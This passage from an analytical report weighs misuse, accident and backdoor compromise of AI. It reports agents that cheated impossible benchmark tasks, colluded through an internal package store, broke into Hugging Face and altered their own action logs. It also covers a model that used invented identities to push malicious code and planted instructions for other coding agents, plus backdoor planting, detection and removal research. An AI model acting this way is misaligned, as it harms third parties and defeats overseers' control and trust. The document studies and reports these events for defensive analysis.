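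Some backdoors were easier to find because they also responded to triggers they hadn't been trained on. A model trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases, so a defender could have found the backdoor without guessing the right politician. But one attack in the benchmark had no trigger phrase and depended on the subject of the conversation. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous real triggers would depend on the model's awareness of its situation, which a search through tokens can't cover.

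Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), works without advance knowledge of the feared behaviour. It exploits models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. AI News reports that the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the sleeper agents that wrote insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 benign models. But even a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none on a sample that small. The scanner also focuses on fixed triggers, so it has the same limitation as the token search.

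### Looking for edited neurons

Directly altering a model's weights may leave marks that a defender can find without knowing the trigger. The backdoor that Microsoft announced in November 2026 changes fewer than ten neurons, chosen because they normally do almost nothing. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one 8-billion-parameter model with seven altered neurons predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded tasks that contained the trigger. The researchers never observed the command in the tasks without the trigger. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came up with the central idea.

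AI agents could also find the edits. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with two hours to inspect it and no clean copy for comparison. There were 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones. Each agent could judge the model tampered with or clean, or say it couldn't tell.

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Unedited models flagged | Unedited models called clean |
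|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

When Astra flagged a model, it was nearly always right, but it never declared a model clean, so a company could not have used it to clear a model for release. Opus did declare models clean, including 47 that had been edited.

Zeng and colleagues then built an automatic detector from the patterns the agents had noticed and others expected from the attack's design. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With so few unedited models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 26%. The detector had also trained on the same kind of edit to the same three base models, so these figures probably overstate how well it would do against an attacker with a different method. For example, a backdoor from poisoned training data might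 leave no unusual neurons.

Backdoors are much easier to detect with a trusted copy of the model, because a defender can compare the two sets of weights number by number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The comparison is useful only if the original is clean, which provenance records can help show.

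### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

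The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is:

90 ÷ 5,085 = 0.018, or 1.8%

A model that passes has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000. But someone has to deal with the 4,995 false alarms, and reducing them helps more than catching the last few backdoors. If the scanner caught every backdoored model but still flagged 5% of clean ones, the share of flagged models that have a backdoor would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. With Astra's rates from the neuron study, it would be about 7%, because Astra flags far fewer clean models, even though it misses more backdoors.

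A second test could narrow the list of flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 81 backdoored models and about 250 clean ones would fail both tests, so about a quarter of the models still flagged would have a backdoor. Real tests probably share some errors, because an odd but harmless model may fail both.

These numbers matter most to a website that hosts thousands of strangers' models. A leading developer releases only a few models a year and can investigate every alarm. Its bigger worry is the 10% of backdoored models that the scanner misses, particularly since a capable attacker would try to build one of those. If he can run the same scanner on his own copy, the 90% detection rate doesn't apply to him.

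### Screening the training data

A developer can also look for poisoned data before training on it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the training data showed signs of the loyalty that the auditors missed. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, read 100 random conversations from each of three training sets and rate how concerning they were.

| Share of poison in the training set | Conversations with the top rating | Poisoned conversations among them |
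|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor doesn't have to catch every poisoned example, because one correct alarm might be enough to start an investigation. But it gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, a false-alarm rate of roughly 2%. If an attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the data and the monitor caught 40% of those examples, about what it managed in the first row, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. A sample of 100 would also contain no poisoned examples about 90% of the time, so the developer would have to screen far more of the data.

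These counts are tiny, and a monitor should notice the conversations because they encouraged political violence and other extreme acts. Other recent work suggests that harmful training data can pass screening entirely.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A developer that can't find a backdoor's trigger may still be able to disable the backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) does this by planting a second backdoor. The defender trains the suspect model to misbehave in response to a trigger the defender has chosen, and then trains it to behave normally when that trigger appears. The second round of training also weakens the attacker's backdoor.

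It seems to work because backdoors with the same purpose use similar internal mechanisms. The researchers compared how different triggers changed the activations in a model's middle and later layers, using a score on which 1 means two changes point in the same direction. Triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, still scored between 0.6 and 0.8. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports a related effect, in which training away one backdoor sharply weakened others in the same model.

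Iwahana and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacker's triggers made the models answer between 55% and 93% of harmful requests before treatment, and between 0% and 7% afterwards. Plain fine-tuning on refusals was much less reliable. After it, the Llama model still answered 24% to 88% of harmful requests, depending on the trigger.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to know what the backdoor makes the model do. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. A developer could plant a dummy for each behaviour it feared, at the risk of damaging the model, but it would have to anticipate the attacker's choice of behaviour. In most of these tests, the desired response was to refuse, which is easy to teach. It's less clear what a developer would train against to remove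 a loyalty expressed through thousands of small judgements. The researchers also didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it and designed a backdoor to withstand it.

Other new methods make different assumptions. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news article whose title means "Your AI may be mined", describes three:

- One finds the directions along which a backdoor acts in the small add-on that fine-tuning produces, and removes them. It cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to less than 10%.
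- Another adds a few separate blocks to the model during training and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests, success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.
- The last needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. The defender trains several copies of the suspect model to respond to different triggers, looks for the components that change in all of them, and suppresses those components.

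A low success rate after treatment doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines a method similar to the first of these. The distinction in its title matters to any company that keeps training a model after cleaning it, because later training could bring back behaviour that was only suppressed. Cutting out parts of a model can also make a backdoor more effective. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of their models' parts, the success rate of a backdoor that made answers hostile rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the models' general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

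### What the proof of undetectable backdoors assumes

All these detectors look for a difference between a backdoored model and a clean one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can sometimes leave no difference that a defender could find in a practical amount of time. The paper assumes that the attacker trains the model, as a company that trains models for clients would. It also deals with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than models that write text or act as agents.

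Their first construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a mechanism that checks whether the input carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A defender who can query the model but not inspect its weights would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, and much of internet security depends on that assumption. A defender who can inspect the weights, however, might notice the extra mechanism.

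The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly rigs the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and it covers only certain simple networks whose first layer is random, which is not how developers build large language models.

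If its assumptions hold, the proof therefore rules out a scanner that works on every possible model. It doesn't show that backdoors from poisoned data are undetectable, because someone who only publishes text on the web controls neither the model's design nor its random numbers. A developer can also keep an attacker from using either construction by running its own training securely, although an executive who controls the whole process might get around that security.

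A client who has to accept a model from someone else is in a weaker position. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build a network whose backdoor survives it. They suggest neutralising some backdoors without detecting them, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the outputs, so that the noise masks the small change that acts as a trigger. This is harder to apply to an agent, because changing a few characters at random can ruin a computer command. But the agent's actions remain visible. If a hidden trigger makes it fetch a program from an unknown server, the request can still appear in the company's network logs, even if nobody can find the backdoor in the weights.

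## Recorded cases of misuse, accident and compromise

In July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving one of their systems through an anonymity network. This led them to discover that an AI agent they were testing had been trying to get malicious code into a real software project. The incident was serious but didn't involve a backdoor, and it counts as an accident because nobody had told the agent to do this. The incidents that investigators have documented in most detail are accidents like this one or cases of misuse. Cases that people cite as compromise are milder and have weaker evidence.

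### Hacking with Claude

AI companies can often see misuse because they can read what people ask their models to do. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out hacking attacks with little human help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 this method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and looked through what the AI stole, but AI agents did much of the work in between.

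One group of attackers appears to work for the Russian state, and public reporting links it to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group used AI at every stage of operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

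Criminals did comparable damage. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

These are clear cases of misuse, because the attackers directed Claude without altering it. Outsiders can't check most of the details, although Microsoft separately described one of the Russian-linked group's methods in July 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show what misuse is usually like. None of the hacking involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

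### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Government agencies learn about misuse from its victims. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined software built for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network.

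Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The NCSC later said that attacks had been increasing since September. Official knowledge can lag events by a couple of months, even for crimes whose victims complain.

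On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Attacks on power or water supplies could become catastrophic more easily than data theft, but the warning is not evidence that any such systems have failed.

### Eleven months without a biological-weapons filter

Anthropic has also disclosed a gap in the filters that stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. As far as Anthropic can tell, nobody seriously exploited the gap.

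A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging of suspicious messages. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them inadequately. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during the eleven months. Sonnet flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained material that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

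This is reassuring, but it depends heavily on Sonnet, because no one read the conversations Sonnet did not flag. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Anthropic also concluded that it probably has other undiscovered problems of this kind.

In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them direct access to Anthropic's models, and used the models without authorisation for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. This incident too counts as misuse, because nobody stole or altered a model, and it caused no known harm.

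### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The largest known accident began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string of characters. OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Over the following days, about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

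Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how this happened. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

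Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained each string, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

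Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the other agents. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions.

TechSpot reports that OpenAI's models also compromised accounts on four other online services. Wijk and colleagues focused on why the agents acted as they did. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

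### Mythos 5 attacks real targets

AISI's incident happened later the same month, while the institute was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

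That agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a trap opened it in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

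Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests, after an evaluation partner accidentally left the models connected to the internet. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

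Anthropic first described these as operational failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

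### Why these accidents needed no attacker

The agents in all these tests were trying to complete tasks their testers had given them. The tasks were very hard or impossible, the agents could reach the internet, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the way the agents acted "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

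A hidden attacker is a weaker explanation for these incidents. OpenAI's agents were trying to work out how a scorer worked, which was of no obvious use to a spy or a criminal. Models from two competing companies also behaved similarly, so a saboteur would have had to corrupt both companies' models. The behaviour sometimes depended on the circumstances as well. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

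An impossible task doesn't explain every case, because AISI found that Mythos 5 also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether this kind of misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. This would also help rule out tampering, because someone could in principle poison a model's training to make it more reckless. Nothing suggests anyone did so here, but a developer can't completely exclude the possibility without finding the source of the trait.

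### The text that reportedly affected DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne say that Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek's R1, and they present this as proof that attacks on the integrity of AI are already happening. Their source is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote.

The post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's R1 dropped its safeguards when a prompt referred to Pliny and his methods. For months, Pliny had kept a public collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) on the code-sharing site GitHub. R1 responded to the prompt without using the internet, so Figueroa and Pliny conclude that it must have learned from this collection during training. They cite no training data or statement from DeepSeek to support this.

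R1's training data may well have included Pliny's work, which was public and popular, but that wouldn't show that his text caused the lapse. If the model's safeguards were weak enough, it might have done the same for a prompt that named an invented hacker. Figueroa and Pliny could have tested this by changing the name, but they report no such comparison.

Pliny got a similar result from another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. According to The Stack, he said this attack worked through the model's search tool, which picked up text he had "seeded into the internet months ago". In that case he hijacked a running system without changing the model itself. The two results look much alike to a user, so the claim about R1 depends heavily on R1's search tool having been off.

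If Figueroa and Pliny are right, R1 had something like a backdoor, with a trigger that ordinary tests would probably miss. Whether it was an attack depends partly on what Pliny intended. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that a large share of the internet is already trying to influence people and AI systems, and would count only data designed to corrupt a model as poisoning. A public collection of jailbreaks could be designed for that purpose, or it could be a reference work for people that a developer failed to filter out. Pliny's remark about seeding text suggests at least some intent. R1 is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed case of data poisoning, and the only reported effect is that it answered requests it should have refused.

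### Grok's instructions and Grok's loyalties

The clearest case of compromise, which involved no poisoned data, occurred in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's usual review. xAI did not name the person responsible.

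This was a compromise, because someone covertly altered a system with no right to do so. It was not a backdoor, because the model's weights stayed the same and there was no trigger. Without a trigger, the odd answers appeared to large numbers of users, and xAI could fix them by restoring the prompt. The harm was limited to a burst of political misinformation. The same access could matter more in a serious attack, since one person could apparently change the instructions of a widely used product without anyone else's approval. Someone with similar access who wanted to stay hidden would have made a less conspicuous change.

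In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's ability to identify its maker. On that account, Grok 4 had a mild accidental loyalty, and nobody had compromised it. Outsiders cannot verify this, but the fact that users could see the searches supports it, because an engineer planting a secret loyalty would presumably have trained the model to hide it.

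### When AI agents do the tampering

AI systems did some of the confirmed tampering with other AI systems in 2026. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents altered copies of the programs they were supposed to attack so that impossible tasks became possible. They apparently got these copies into the company's internal software store, and later gained administrator access to it. Wijk and colleagues did not see the agents get the store to deliver an altered program in place of the original. If the agents had done this, they could have changed what OpenAI's other agents downloaded and ran.

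AISI found that Mythos 5 had tried to place hidden instructions where other companies' coding agents might read and follow them. If an agent had followed them, an accident in a test would have compromised another company's AI system. Neither episode began with a person who wanted to corrupt an AI, so both count as accidents here, although defenders would have to treat them as tampering.

Human attackers also hijack AI systems that are already in use. Anthropic lists planted instructions aimed at OpenClaw, a popular agent program, among the techniques of opportunistic hackers. This is a weak form of compromise because such hijackings rarely last.

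### What the counts can show

Misuse is by far the most frequent of the three, at least among countable cases. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But that total covers every kind of policy violation, including use from countries where the company doesn't offer its services, so it is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, which might involve only a handful of those accounts or none. The total also leaves out people who run open models on their own computers, where no company reads their requests.

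Accidents can go unnoticed for longer than one might expect, even when nobody is trying to hide them.

| Problem | Time before discovery | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's altered system prompt | About a day | Strange public answers |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | Up to three days | Unusual network traffic |
| Contractors' access to Anthropic's models | Several weeks | An outside tip |
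| Attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | About seven months | Staff gathering transcripts for METR |

The last of these happened in January 2026. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for such cases in July but missed this one, because the search left out some runs that also had internet access. After finding it in August, the company scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Zvi notes that only events at OpenAI prompted the original search, and he doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice if its models behaved very badly. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's mechanism for keeping certain data out of training also failed repeatedly.

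A backdoor should be harder to notice than any of these, because whoever plants it is trying to hide it. The known cases of compromise are therefore probably the clumsy or publicised ones. Grok's altered prompt was obvious to the public, and Pliny announced his own success.

A simple calculation shows how little a lack of discoveries would prove. If there are *n* backdoors in use and defenders have a chance *d* of discovering each one, the chance that they discover none is:

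(1 − *d*)ⁿ

The table shows how many backdoors would have to be planted in leading models before the chance that nobody had confirmed any of them fell below 5%.

| Chance of discovering each backdoor | Number that would make a clean record surprising |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

There are only a few dozen leading models, so if defenders would discover just 1% of backdoors, finding none would be very weak evidence that none exist. It would still make hidden backdoors slightly less likely, so anyone who claims that there are many needs other evidence.

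None of the three routes has produced a catastrophe, which would be much harder to miss than a backdoor. But investigators could mistake its cause. If an altered coding agent brought down a power grid through a flaw that looked like an ordinary bug, they might well record it as an accident, especially now that they have seen unaltered agents do reckless things.

The absence of catastrophes is also weak evidence about which route is more likely to cause one, because capable agents have been in wide use only briefly. The earlier worked comparison used invented yearly chances of catastrophe of one in 1,000 for misuse and one in 2,000 for compromise. At those rates, the chance of no catastrophe in three years would be 99.7% for misuse and 99.85% for compromise, so three years without one would barely help to show which route is riskier.

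## What experts and AI developers judge the risks to be

The record of past cases is too short to rank the three routes, so any ranking has to rely on judgement. Experts and AI companies have published risk estimates for several kinds of AI catastrophe, but these tend to count compromised systems under other categories instead of separately.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

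For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments add no new AI safeguards, and once on the assumption that they adopt practical, cost-effective ones. These are the average chances of catastrophe for the four risks that bear most on the three routes:

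| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

The category closest to misuse, weapons and cyberattacks, has a higher average than misalignment, but the difference is not reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the weapons and cyberattacks average runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes misalignment's 17%. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the two figures come from partly different groups.

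In another question, all the experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Misalignment was not in the top five. This comparison is fairer, though it measures worry rather than probability.

The high figure for dangerous capabilities doesn't help to rank the routes, because the category covers abilities such as hacking and deception that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or some other failure.

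### Where a compromised model would fit

Compromised models had no category of their own. The closest was "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", which covers weaknesses that let someone gain access to a system, steal data or manipulate it into unsafe behaviour. A backdoor fits that description, but so do a data leak and an agent hijacked by a malicious web page. The category was not among the five the experts thought most severe, although they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with new safeguards.

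One expert on AI security expected frequent incidents but judged the likelihood of a catastrophe "low but plausible", perhaps through an attack on critical services or tampering with widely used software. Another was more worried that models process all instructions the same way, whether from an administrator or a stranger. Saeri and colleagues chose such comments partly because several experts shared these views. However, the comments don't show how many experts had backdoors in mind when they gave their ratings.

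An expert who did think of the poisoned coding agent could have counted it under a different risk. It is a means of cyberattack. It could also count as misalignment, because it acts against its designers' goals and the survey's definition allows for people introducing the fault during development. A secretly loyal model that helped its principal seize power might have been counted under concentration of power. The figures for the other risks may therefore already include some of the experts' concern about compromise, and there is no way to separate it out.

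### How literally to take the percentages

The experts' estimate of a 21% chance over five years is equivalent to about 4.6% a year. That is about 46 times the invented figure of one in 1,000 a year that the earlier worked comparison used for misuse.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described harm that "could kill millions". In the survey, more than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $100 billion.

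The survey's scale is stricter for political harm. "Authoritarian takeover" is at the second-highest level, and only global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in is at the highest. An AI-enabled coup in one country is a catastrophe in the sense used here, but it might therefore not count towards the 18% for concentration of power. The definition of that risk also focuses on inequality and the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, and doesn't mention coups.

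Professional forecasters might give much lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have put the probability at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for disasters that kill 800 million people. They also cite research showing that specialists often assign much higher odds to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

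The study's funding is less concerning. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but it has no obvious reason to want one route to rank above another. Only nine of the experts said they worked at a frontier AI company. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take both misuse and misalignment seriously, but it doesn't reliably establish which is more likely.

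### Anthropic's ratings before the summer of 2026

AI companies know far more about their own models than most experts do, but they also have more to lose by publishing bad news. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, rated four threats from the company's models:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by the models themselves | Very low but not negligible |
| Rapid, disruptive progress from automated research | Very low |
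| People using AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| People using AI to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In February, the company gave its highest rating to a form of misuse. It rated the threats in words rather than probabilities, so readers can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

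Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly leaves out deliberate tampering with the model. It excludes threats in which intentional harm by people plays a central role, and it discusses tampering only as a gap in the argument about dangerous goals arising by accident. Anthropic reasons that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals because its training was similar to that of earlier models, which people had used widely without finding signs of such goals. But it acknowledges that poisoned data or other sabotage could give a new model quite different aims even if Anthropic's methods stayed the same. The company has measures against such attacks but "cannot rule them out definitively".

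The same document contains some evidence that a hidden aim is hard to plant. When Anthropic's researchers tried to train misaligned models on purpose, small changes to the normal process did not readily make a model coherently or subtly misaligned. The researchers had to use what Anthropic calls heavy-handed training to prepare a model for an auditing experiment, in which four teams looked for its hidden objective. They then needed another intensive round of training to stop the model from readily confessing.

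Anthropic takes this as a sign that accidents are unlikely. It is also mildly reassuring about secret loyalties, because an attacker would have to get that extra training past colleagues. But the models in these studies were weaker than Opus 4.6, and an executive who controlled the whole training process could probably do the extra training.

The February ratings could become outdated as Anthropic delegated more work to its models. The company wrote that harm from sabotage would be "highly plausible" if AI routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. Claude's share of the company's research rose sharply over the next six months.

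### What changed in August

The misalignment rating stayed the same until the summer. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 safety documentation, which had described the risk as "low" when the main text said "very low".

On 14 August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in a new Risk Report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the documentation for its next models, Anthropic referred to "increased uncertainty" after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents were accidents, so the higher rating is almost no evidence about the risk from compromised models. The rating was also provisional, because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks during AISI's tests.

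Anthropic's August report does, however, separate misalignment that emerges naturally in training from misalignment that a person or an AI has engineered. This is close to the distinction between accident and compromise, except that an AI corrupting its successor without any human intending it would count as an accident here.

Nearly all of Anthropic's detailed argument concerns natural misalignment. The company lists eight ways a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe, such as weakening safety research, poisoning the training data of future models or undermining decisions in a major government. It then classifies cases of natural misalignment by whether the company already knows about the fault and how widely it appears.

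| Natural misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards contain the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and widespread | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low expected harm, on weaker evidence | Likely |

Much of this depends on Anthropic's view that its current models are unlikely to be able to plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving signs that its monitoring would catch. If that is right, the absence of such signs is good evidence that the models have no dangerous aims.

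### The case that engineered misalignment is unlikely

Anthropic also rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, but gives a much shorter argument. It argues that inserting a capable backdoor and keeping it hidden would be difficult with its current training process. It also doubts that many people would want to do this, because people mostly act in their own interest and would gain little from causing a catastrophe.

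The argument from difficulty is the stronger of the two, at least for elaborate loyalties, which nobody has yet shown they can plant in a frontier model. It is weaker for simple backdoors, which researchers have planted many times in smaller models. The absence of warning signs is also less reassuring here, because a backdoor can stay dormant.

The argument from motive depends on the attacker seeing the result as a catastrophe, but an attacker does not have to want disaster for its own sake. An executive who used a loyal model to take over a government would see the takeover as a success. A hostile state might plant flaws in American software to prepare for a war it hoped to avoid, and use them only if war came.

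Anthropic is also partly judging its own staff and leaders. An executive who could plant a secret loyalty in a model might also be able to influence what the company published about the risk. Nothing suggests that this has happened at Anthropic, but no company can rule it out by assessing itself.

Outside reviewers can help, but they have mostly focused on other parts of the report. METR's review covered automated research. The Next Web argued that the lapse in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which the company disclosed in the same report, was more serious than the change in the misalignment rating. Zvi found some of the disclosures alarming but was moderately reassured overall, provided Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would admit to all of them.

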